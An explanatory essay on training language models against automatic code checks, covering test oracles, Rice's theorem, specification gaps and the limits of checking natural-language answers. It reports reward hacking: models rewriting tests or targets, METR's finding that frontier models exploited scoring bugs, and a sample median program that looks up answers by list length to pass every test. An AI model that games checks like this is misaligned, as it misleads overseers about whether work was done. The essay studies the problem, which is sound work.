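# Automatic checking of code and of natural-language answers, and where reward hacking appears

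## How models are trained by running their code

Reinforcement learning from code execution trains language models to program by running the code they write and basing the reward on the result. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict existing text, including a great deal of code. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure shifts the model's probabilities towards the attempts that scored well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that training against automatic checks, in mathematics as well as code, had become the major new stage of building language models that year (quoted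 in Willison, 2025).

The score is a proxy for whether the program works, and it measures something narrower, usually whether the program passes a set of tests. Models sometimes learn to get the score without solving the task. This is called reward hacking, and how much the automatic check itself causes it is an open question.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a training run in unusual detail. Each step began with 32 questions. In one of the paper's programming problems, the model is given a word and a number k, and must count the unbroken stretches of the word in which every letter present occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For the word "igigee" and k = 2, the answer is 3: "igig", "ee" and the whole word.

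The model reads a problem and writes some reasoning followed by a program. It does this 16 times per problem, and the programs differ because the model chooses each token partly by chance. Each step covers 32 problems, for a total of 512 attempts. Some will be right, some will miss a corner case, and some won't run at all.

Next comes the checking. A compiler translates program text into instructions that a machine can execute, and it rejects text that breaks the rules of the programming language. Plenty of wrong programs compile, so most of the work falls to unit tests. A unit test is a few lines of code that call one piece of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one:

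```
def test_short_word():
    assert count_complete("igigee", 2) == 3
```

Software engineers call the source of the expected value, 3, the test oracle. The files and scripts that load the program, run the tests and report the outcome make up the test harness. Programming-contest sites don't publish their original tests, so for part of its data DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed the flaws in known incorrect solutions.

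The programs run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where code that loops forever or deletes files does no damage outside. The paper *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a typical setup, which caps memory and sets a time limit of three times what the reference solution needs, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of the whole procedure in about twenty lines of Python. The script saves the program and the tests in separate files, starts the test runner, and waits at most three seconds. It returns 1.0 if the runner finishes with the exit code for success and 0.0 otherwise. According to a comment in the script, a production system needs a hardened sandbox and no network access.

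In symbols, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the reward for a program C, with test inputs I and expected outputs O, essentially as

$$R(C)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j)=O_j \text{ for every test } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where Exec(C, I) is whatever the program outputs when it runs on I. The same paper attaches a condition: the reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and the expected outputs trustworthy. Some setups give partial credit instead. In *ExecVerify* (2026) the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. Either way, the readability of the program and its behaviour on inputs that nobody tested have no effect on the number.

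The last part of the step is the update. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earned reward r_i, its "advantage" is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

with std the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each failing attempt gets about −0.6 (leaving aside a separate reward that DeepSeek gave for correct formatting). The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. Two brakes keep the network from lurching: a clipping rule that restrains each update, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Then the next 32 questions come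 up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that the company trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 such steps.

If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns only from problems that it passes on some attempts and fails on others. The advantage applies to the whole attempt. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning and rewarded only the final result, so anything in a passing attempt becomes more likely, whether it was good reasoning, a lucky guess or a line that returns 3 whenever the word is "igigee".

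Much current training replaces the single program with an agent, a model that works in many steps, reading files, running commands, editing code and looking at the results until it ends the run. The reward still comes at the end. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the training system waits until the agent has exited, copies the test into the sandbox from outside, runs it, deletes it and records a pass or a fail. This delay ensures that the agent never has access to the test. The project also checked its 14,601 practice environments before training and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because they failed checks on their own starting state. An agent in such an environment could have solved the task correctly and still scored 0. *CodeMidas* (2026) also uses GRPO to train coding agents, on tests that the project synthesised.

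### A fixed procedure or a learned judge

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a neural network supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a fixed verification function. Its main examples were mathematics problems and instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify, so RLVR was never limited to code. Besides 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks with unit tests, DeepSeek's training data also included mathematics questions, which a script marked by matching the final answer against a reference, and multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

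A script can't check a poem or a piece of advice against a reference in this way. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. It had an existing language model compare each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, then averaged the judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner. Using a model's judgments in place of people's is a common way to reduce human labeling. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

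DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic. In January 2025 it explained that it had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would take more computing power and complicate the process. A graph in its paper shows that as training against the helpfulness reward model went on, the reward kept rising while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. The graph is evidence against one learned reward model, but it doesn't measure how often the test-based reward went wrong.

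The broader conclusion still caught on. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lists the unambiguous rewards of mathematics and code among the reasons reinforcement learning had begun to work for language models, and credits them with avoiding the reward hacking problems of RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly says that most such setups don't use learned reward models because models in these domains are robust to over-optimization, which means training so hard on a score that quality falls while the score rises.

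### Verifiability as a forecast

If cheap checks make for good training, then they should also predict which tasks AI will master. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made that argument in July 2025. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do: a sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Some are about even, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. For others the checking is the hard part. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, and finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five parts:

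1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei also points out that people can move a task up this scale by doing work in advance, and code is the main example. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written enough tests, every later check is quick.

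"Proportional" is a figure of speech, since verifiability has no unit. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wei cites the popular AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), nearly all of which were easy to check and had been solved by then, but concedes that a benchmark that was hard to check would have struggled to become popular. Still, the list is useful for examining the claim about code. A test suite provides speed and scale almost automatically, but it provides low noise only to the extent that the tests are good.

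Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He argued that the best predictor of what the new kind of software can do is whether a model can practise the task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automatic process can score any attempt). Karpathy held that this drives the "jagged" frontier of AI, where models are very strong at some tasks and weak at others. A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly welcomed the focus but warned that verification might be harder than training the models. Neither Wei's five properties nor Karpathy's three include resistance to models getting around the check, unless "low noise" covers it.

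### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score from the checker in a way that defeats what the task-setter wanted. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give about the smallest possible example in *Countdown-Code*. A model must combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file holds the test. The model can fill in a correct expression, but it can also change the target to something easy or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when it passes the test but fails the separate check. Theorists call the test result a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the task-setter wants.

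The definition doesn't require code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a learned reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models in training started mentioning them. Common usage doesn't require training either. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied the term to finished models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the setup of the task. The US standards agency NIST uses "reward hacking" for the problem in training and calls it cheating when it happens in an evaluation. The wider usage is convenient, although a finished model receives only a score when it is tested, not a reward.

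An ordinary bug can produce the same score as a hack. A program for the counting problem might handle every tested word and break on some untested one. The checker's acceptance of that program is a false pass, even though nothing in the program is aimed at the tests. In the arithmetic game, bugs and hacks are easy to tell apart, because a model can pass the test without solving the problem only by editing something it should have left alone. Khalifa and colleagues then moved on to ordinary programming problems, with some tests visible to the model and others hidden. There, a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply be wrong. They had another language model check the solutions for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that could not generalise. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.60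 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Counts of reward hacking in realistic code therefore usually depend on a judgement about what a program was for.

Lack of ability is different from reward hacking. A model that can't solve a problem normally fails the tests and gets no reward. Khalifa and colleagues leave such failures out of their count, because a model that failed every test would otherwise look honest. Inability can still lead to hacking, and the OpenAI model that generated their example solutions sometimes cheated when it found no correct answer. Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for hacking, at least in the cases METR describes, because the models showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour and disavowed it when asked.

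If the solutions to a benchmark's problems were in a model's training text, the model may reproduce one from memory, and its score will overstate its skill. This is a measurement problem rather than reward hacking, because the program still works for anyone who wanted it. It does count as reward hacking if the model searches for an existing solution during a task it was meant to solve from scratch.

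In January 2025 DeepSeek chose fixed checks for code partly to avoid reward hacking, yet in June METR reported models exploiting scoring code. One possible explanation, the checkability explanation, is that reward hacking appears in code-trained models because a machine can check code by running it. An automatic reward takes little compute, so training can run for thousands of steps against whatever gaps the tests contain. The question to be tested is whether this explanation is right.

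## What running a program settles, and what it needs from a specification

The checkability explanation depends on the claim that a machine can check code by running it. Half of this is exactly true: when a computer runs a program on an input, the result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the program. But the result arrives without a label marking it right or wrong, and somebody has to supply that from outside. A short Python function shows both halves. It finds the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the list is in order:

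```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Here `len` gives the length of the list, `%` gives the remainder after a division, and `//` divides and rounds down. Python counts positions from zero, so `s[0]` is the first item.

### What the rules of the language fix

Take the call median([7, 1, 5]). Sorting makes s the list [1, 5, 7], and n is 3. The computer then evaluates the condition after `if`, replacing one piece at a time:

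```
n % 2 == 1
3 % 2 == 1
1 == 1
True
```

The condition is true, so the function returns s[3 // 2], which is s[1], or 5. For [7, 1, 5, 3], the remainder is 0 and the condition is false, so the last line averages the two middle numbers, 3 and 5, and returns 4.0. Even the empty list has a definite outcome. With n equal to 0, the last line looks up s[-1], which in Python means the last item. An empty list has no last item, so the program stops with an IndexError.

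A formal semantics makes this kind of account mathematical. It defines what every construct in a programming language does, and in one common style it consists of rules for rewriting a program step by step. If σ is the record of what each variable currently holds, two of the rules are

$$\langle \textbf{if}\ \mathrm{True}\ \textbf{then}\ A\ \textbf{else}\ B,\ \sigma\rangle \to \langle A,\ \sigma\rangle$$

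$$\langle \textbf{if}\ \mathrm{False}\ \textbf{then}\ A\ \textbf{else}\ B,\ \sigma\rangle \to \langle B,\ \sigma\rangle$$

and a further rule covers a condition that isn't yet True or False: rewrite the condition by one step and look again. At each point in the evaluation of median exactly one rule applies, so each input leads to exactly one result. Someone who misreads the function changes nothing. Nor does its name matter. Call it `mean` and it will mislead every programmer who sees it, while returning the same numbers as before.

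Programming languages differ in how completely their rules cover the possible cases. Python's reference manual gives its rules in English rather than mathematics. Some cases are deliberately undefined in C, such as reading past the end of an array, and a compiler may then produce almost any behaviour. For a function as simple as median, the rules fully determine the behaviour.

Some checks don't require running the program. Python's compiler rejects a missing colon before the first line executes. A type checker also checks whether each operation receives the right kind of data. If the programmer declares that median takes a list of numbers and returns a number, the type checker will flag the call median("cat"). But it will accept an incorrect version whose whole body is `return xs[0]`, because the first item of the list is also a number. It also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose the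 function contained the line `if n < 0: return "none"`, where n is the length of the list. A length is never negative, so the line can never take effect, but the type checker still reports an error because the line returns a word instead of a number. Type checkers work from the text of a program and are designed to always finish, and the tradeoff is that they raise some false alarms of this kind.

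Some programs can give different results for the same input. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. Each thread has to read the counter, add 1 and write the sum back. If one thread finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read 5 before either writes, it ends at 6. The language permits both orders, and the operating system's scheduling determines which one happens. Clocks, random numbers and network connections can also make results vary. So can time limits, since a sandbox that stops every program after 10 seconds may fail a program on a busy machine and pass it on an idle one. Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. For programs like these, the rules permit more than one result, and a single run shows only one of them.

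### From some inputs to all inputs

Even where each input has one result, a test covers only one input. There are about 2 × 10^96 possible lists of just ten 32-bit integers, which is far too many to try. A tester tries some of them and hopes that the program behaves similarly on the rest.

If the inputs are an independent random sample, the strength of that hope is easy to calculate. A program that is wrong on a share p of inputs passes n tests with probability

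$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 random tests. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 tests. If the program is wrong on one input in a million, 100 tests will almost never reveal the error, and bringing the chance of a pass down to 5% takes about three million. If all 16 attempts at a problem in a training step like DeepSeek's are wrong, each on a different 1% of inputs, about six of them on average will pass 100 random tests. The update then makes those six more likely and the other ten less likely, although none is better than the rest.

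"1% of inputs" also means 1% of the inputs the tester samples from. The median function above has an error that some ways of sampling would miss. The largest number that Python's standard floating-point format can hold is about 1.8 × 10^308. Given a list of two numbers, both 1.7 × 10^308, the function adds them, exceeds the limit and returns infinity instead of 1.7 × 10^308. A tester who only draws numbers between 0 and 1,000 won't find this error, however many tests they run.

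The formula has a more fragile assumption, which is that the program doesn't depend on the tests. The teaching website Invent with Python sets median as an exercise and tells students that their solution is correct if a given set of checks all come out true. There are four individual checks, followed by a loop that shuffles one list of nine numbers 1,000 times and expects the answer 6 each time. This program passes all 1,004:

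```
def median(numbers):
    return {0: None, 3: 2, 9: 6, 10: 5.5}[len(numbers)]
```

The program looks up the length of the list in a small table and ignores the numbers. It is wrong on nearly every list, but it passes with probability 1. The thousand shuffles would catch a student who forgot to sort, which is presumably their purpose, but they don't help catch a program written with knowledge of the checks. How often real test suites let wrong programs through has to be measured.

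An obvious alternative is to have a machine read the program and work out whether it is right on every input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a dissertation of 1951, rules out a general method. Suppose someone had built a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it gives the same results as median on every list. Take any other program a and any input i for it, and write

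```
def t(xs):
    run(a, i)
    return median(xs)
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` reaches its last line and behaves exactly like `median`. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns. So we can tell from the checker's answer about `t` whether `a` stops on `i`, without running `t`.

But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can settle that question for every program. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applies it to its own text and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the answer is "stops", and stop if the answer is "loops forever", so either answer would be wrong. Hence the checker for median can't exist. The same construction works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, with a small adjustment when programs that never return anything count as having it.

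The theorem rules out a single method that is always right about all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is correct, or from building a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Programmers can also supply a program together with a proof for a machine to check. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements that somebody supplies. They prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both, and conclude that finding is harder. Test-based training avoids the theorem because it only runs the program on a few inputs, and fails any program that doesn't finish in time.

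### Where the expected answer comes from

Running median([7, 1, 5, 3]) produces 4.0, but doesn't show whether 4.0 is right. A unit test can check the result only because someone has already written down the expected value.

Software engineers have studied this dependence for decades. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden, and define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Formally, their oracle D takes a record of what the tester did and what the system did in response, and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some records. They compare D with an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know outside trivial cases.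 For a record a,

$$D \text{ is sound if } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a), \qquad D \text{ is complete if } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

An oracle is sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour (a false pass) and complete if it never rejects right behaviour (a false fail). According to Barr and colleagues, an oracle can't, in general, be both.

They also point out that researchers had spent nearly four decades successfully automating the generation of test inputs, but that this progress did not supply the expected outputs. In most industrial testing, they write, the tester has no formal specification and must check behaviour by hand. Of the 694 publications that the survey collected from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with oracles derived from a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on obvious faults like crashes, and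 56 dealt with how to cope without any automatic oracle.

Elaine Weyuker made the difficulty well known in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). People often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with. One solution is to compare it with the output of a second program written separately for the same task, which Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but both may contain the same mistake even when they agree. DeepSeek's use of known correct solutions to remove bad tests draws on the same idea, and it works for contest problems because people have already solved them.

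In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed another partial remedy. Their example of a program without a practical oracle finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that each step of the path follows a real connection, but confirming that no shorter path exists is hard in a large network. If connections work in both directions, though, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program both ways and compare. The tester can also pick a point along the path and check that the distances from x to that point and from that point to y add up to the total. Neither check requires knowing the true distance. Such a necessary relation between the results of several runs is now called a metamorphic relation.

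Chen and colleagues were especially interested in tests that a program had passed. In one of their examples, a program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It starts in the middle, at 15, and moves into the upper or lower half as needed, but a bug makes it skip one item whenever it moves up. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6. Their method then uses this passed test to choose the next inputs, the neighbours 18 and 40, which are at positions 5 and 7. The program reports that neither is in the list.

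A correct program for median should satisfy several relations. Shuffling the list shouldn't change the result, adding 10 to every number should raise it by 10, and reversing every sign should reverse the sign of the result. A program that returns the ordinary average satisfies all three. It fails a fourth relation, that making the largest number larger should have no effect on lists of three or more numbers. But a program that drops the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest still passes. Each new relation excludes some wrong programs, but someone who already knows what a median is has to think of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method generally needs knowledge of the problem domain.

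### Several defensible medians

The definition of a median doesn't fully specify what a median function should return for a list with an even number of items. For the list [1, 3, 5, 7], the median function in Python's *statistics* module averages the middle two values and returns 4.0, while median_low returns 3 and median_high returns 5. Python's documentation recommends the low median for discrete data when the user prefers an actual data point to a number in between. The choice matters more for data that can be ordered but not averaged, such as the shirt sizes small, medium, large and extra large.

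The empty list is worse. Python's statistics module raises a dedicated error, StatisticsError. The tests on Invent with Python require None, Python's value for "nothing here". At least one published JavaScript version returns NaN, "not a number". The function at the start of this section crashes with an IndexError. That was an accident, but crashing on meaningless input is arguably better than returning a value that goes unnoticed into later calculations. Each of these behaviors is defensible, and running the code can't show which one is right.

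The median function in Python's standard library would therefore fail the Invent with Python exercise. Whether that is a false fail depends on what the person who set the exercise wanted. The written instructions help somewhat, but their sentence about the empty list refers to mode(), the subject of the next exercise, apparently by mistake. The test is unambiguous, so here it specifies the task more exactly than the English does, and a programmer who sees only the English has to guess.

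People disagree about the correct output of median only for particular inputs, and a sentence in the task description could settle those. Nobody disputes that the median of [1, 5, 7] is 5, and a program that returns 7 is wrong by any standard. Keles, who blogs about programming and verification, concludes from such disagreements that correctness is ultimately subjective, because no two people would write the same tests for the same system. That is too strong for median, but larger programs have many more inputs open to disagreement, and the people writing the description won't think of them all. Keles's warning that a perfect prover doesn't guarantee good theorems is more convincing, because the system that turns a vague specification into formal statements has to choose an interpretation and may choose the wrong one.

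### Correctness and intent

A specification decides all the open cases in advance, and a program is correct in an exact sense if it does what the specification requires. In *The Limits of Correctness*, addressed to a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that even a proof of correctness leaves open the most important question, which is whether the specification fits the world. He began with an incident from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles on the way because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The system's designers hadn't thought of the moon, so Smith observed that a specification written in their terms wouldn't have mentioned it either. The program could have been proved to meet that specification, and the false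 alarm would still have occurred.

Smith's smallest example is a program that factors a number C. The specification is to produce, given C, numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs have been proved correct, but neither does what the programmer wanted. Smith says the proof establishes "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, and that calling this "correctness" is somewhere between misleading and immoral.

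The general argument behind the example is that anyone who specifies a program first builds a model of the part of the world it will deal with, keeping some features and ignoring others. Proofs deal only with the relationship between the program and the model, not with whether the model fits the world. Smith adds that simulations have the same limit, because they are built from the model. So does much of the software that AI systems practise on. If the designer of a simulated customer database never imagined two customers with the same name, neither the practice tasks nor the tests will include them.

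Smith also imagines ordering a refrigerator with a written specification requiring an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, half a cubic metre of space, and so on. A cold plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. Conversely, a customer could put a running toaster inside and complain that the refrigerator no longer meets the temperature requirement. In testing terms, the bag is a false pass and the toaster complaint is a false fail. Human suppliers avoid most such problems because they read contracts using common sense, which Smith noted the computer programs of 1985 lacked.

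Current language models have plenty of the relevant background knowledge, and would not need to be told that a refrigerator should have walls. The models that METR caught exploiting scoring code evidently had some idea of what users wanted. But in test-based training, the test suite that determines a model's reward still has no such knowledge and only compares values.

People have long asked whether intent could be brought inside the formal system. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their attack on program verification with a passage from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who imagines someone offering a precise definition of logical correctness to match a vague intuitive feeling. Rosser asks how anyone would show that the two are the same. A proof would need precise statements of both, and the feeling is too vague to provide one. Smith also asks whose feeling it is. In the weapons case,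 the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and several levels down a technician is told to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four. For judging a coding task, the intent of whoever set the task is enough, though a large company's software also has a chain like this behind it.

The philosopher James Fetzer took the scepticism further in the 1980s and argued that mathematics can't guarantee what a physical machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument only works against someone who thinks formal verification makes testing unnecessary. Physics is mathematical too, and E = mc² has had dramatic effects in the real world. Paulson grants that all models simplify and that people have exaggerated what their proofs cover, but sees this as a reason to state results carefully.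 This seems right, and Smith would probably have agreed, since Smith called trying to construct a proof very useful because it forces people to spell out their assumptions. Smith's remark that proofs only reached programs of a few hundred lines is out of date, but the argument about factors of 14 doesn't depend on length.

egdaylight, a blogger, quotes a column by the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson that supports Smith from the side of practice. Leveson holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, the programs in question mostly did what their specifications required.

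A test suite is also a specification, written as a list of examples. It has both the weakness that Smith describes and the sampling problem. More tests from the same author help with the sampling problem by reducing the share of untested inputs, but they don't fix requirements that the author missed or got wrong. If the author mistakenly believes that users want None for an empty list, any tests the author adds for that case will also require None.

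### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism about training on checkable tasks, including Wei's, relies on the intuition that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. In computer science, this intuition appears in the study of NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, including Wei's example of sudoku when the grid can be any size.

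Critics reply that this conclusion comes from the choice of problems, since checking is naturally easier than solving among problems with easy checks. In other cases the reverse is true. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Multiplying two large primes is also quick, but there is no publicly known quick way to recover them from their product alone.

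Defenders of the intuition reasonably reply to the example about stopping that somebody who asks for a program that stops doesn't have to accept an arbitrary one. If the program is too tangled to follow, the customer can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Critics respond that a producer who wants to deceive will look for a program that appears simple but isn't. The checker has to be ready for every trick, because the producer needs only one to succeed. It may well be easier to write secure software than to confirm that a stranger's software is secure.

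Much of the disagreement dissolves once it is clear what needs checking. Let R(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for the input x, and let P be a program. There are two different claims:

$$R(x, P(x)) \text{ for one given } x \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(x, P(x)) \text{ for every } x$$

The claim about one input is quick to check whenever R itself is quick to evaluate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a system of linear equations. Solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns by the standard method takes about 300 million multiplications, while substituting the solution back into the equations takes one million. But to confirm that one list is the sorted version of another, a checker must make sure that no number has gone missing, and Chen and colleagues note that doing this with certainty takes about as long as sorting. With a good method, finding the median of a long list and checking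 a proposed median both take time roughly proportional to the list's length. A claim about one input can also involve a claim about every alternative, as in the shortest-path problem, where "shortest" means no longer than any other path.

Checking an answer can take less work if the producer supplies extra information with it. If the path-finding program also reports the distance from the start to every other point, a checker can go through the connections once and confirm that none of them gives a shorter route to any point than the reported distance. If none does, and the path is as long as the reported distance to its endpoint, the path is the shortest. In the same way, but on a larger scale, a proof supplied with a program helps a checker confirm that the program is correct.

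When people call a program correct, they usually mean that it is correct on every input. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding this, and tests can only sample the inputs. But a single counterexample refutes the claim. If someone says that median fails on two copies of 1.7 × 10^308, anyone can run it and see. So it is often easy to confirm a reported bug but hard to confirm that there are no more. A developer who keeps asking an AI system for bugs and fixing them will end up with better software, but the system's failure to find more bugs never proves that the software is correct.

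A model may also fail to learn a task whose individual answers are quick to check. Keles uses the example of splitting a large number into primes. Multiplying the proposed primes takes a moment, but a wrong answer gives no hint about how to improve it. Keles exaggerates in suggesting that nothing much better than brute force exists, since mathematicians have far faster methods, though none quick enough for very large numbers. Even so, the check gives no partial credit for a wrong answer, so the task lacks the continuous reward on Wei's list.

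The best answer to the example about stopping was for a person to send back any program they couldn't follow. The training procedure also lacks this step. A test-based reward ignores readability, so the lookup table for median gets full marks.

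## Why most natural-language answers cannot be checked this way

A test suite can check a median function because running the function produces a value, and someone has already written down what that value should be. Most answers in ordinary language can't be run to produce a value, have no correct value written down in advance, or both. Ambiguity, which people often blame, is only one of four obstacles, and the other three would remain even if every sentence had a single exact meaning.

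### Sentences with several meanings

"Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that there is one woman whom all the men love. If L(m, w) means that m loves w, the two readings are

$$\forall m\,\exists w\; L(m,w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists w\,\forall m\; L(m,w)$$

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Suppose Adam and Carl are the only men, Adam loves only Beth, and Carl loves only Dana. Then the first reading is true and the second is false. A checker has to pick a reading before it can mark the sentence right or wrong.

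The logician Richard Montague argued in *Universal grammar* (1970) that ordinary language can be treated exactly. He saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians, and set out one mathematical theory for both. In this theory, every rule for combining words has a matching rule for combining their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives an example. Let "walk" mean the set of individuals who walk, and "sing" the set of those who sing. Then "walk and sing" means the overlap of the two sets, and "John walks and sings" is true if John is in the overlap, from which it follows that John walks.

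An ambiguous sentence is one that the rules can build in more than one way, each with exactly one meaning. In "every man loves a woman", joining "every man" to "loves a woman" gives the reading in which the men may love different women. For the reading in which they all love the same woman, the rules first build "every man loves him₁", where "him₁" is a placeholder, and then replace the placeholder with "a woman".

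Montague worked this out only for deliberately small fragments of English, and later linguists changed or dropped much of the machinery. But suppose the project had succeeded completely. Then anyone could write the two readings as precisely as a line of Python:

```
all(any(loves(m, w) for w in women) for m in men)
any(all(loves(m, w) for m in men) for w in women)
```

A computer can evaluate both lines in an instant, once somebody has supplied the lists of men and women and the function `loves`.

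### Truth that depends on the world

Formal semantics doesn't supply that function. In Montague's theory, the meaning of a sentence is itself a function, which takes a possible world and a moment of time and returns true or false. This gives the sentence's truth value in every possible world, but doesn't help anyone find out which world is ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the approach isn't about any particular situation, such as the real world. Kimberley's doctoral thesis on meaning gives the general principle that a sentence's content and the world together determine whether the sentence is true.

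Logic alone cannot confirm most of the answers people want, because those answers could have been false. It can confirm a sentence such as "John is ill or he is not ill", which is true whatever John's health, and a checker could in principle also use it to reject an answer that contradicts itself.

The sentence "The library on Mill Road opens at nine on Sundays" is clear in context and has precise truth conditions, but checking it means going there, telephoning, or trusting a website, and the answer may change next month. Checking other sentences requires a census, a laboratory, or a ten-year wait. The result of median([7, 1, 5]), by contrast, depends only on the program and its input.

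A stored reference answer helps when someone has already found the answer, as with DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions. But people often ask a question because nobody they know has the answer. Weyuker described the same difficulty for programs.

### Many acceptable answers

There are thousands of good ways to explain to a ten-year-old why the moon has phases. *DIVERGE* (2026), a project on open-ended information seeking, notes that the number of reasonable answers to such questions may be unlimited, so it is impractical to collect them in advance as an answer key.

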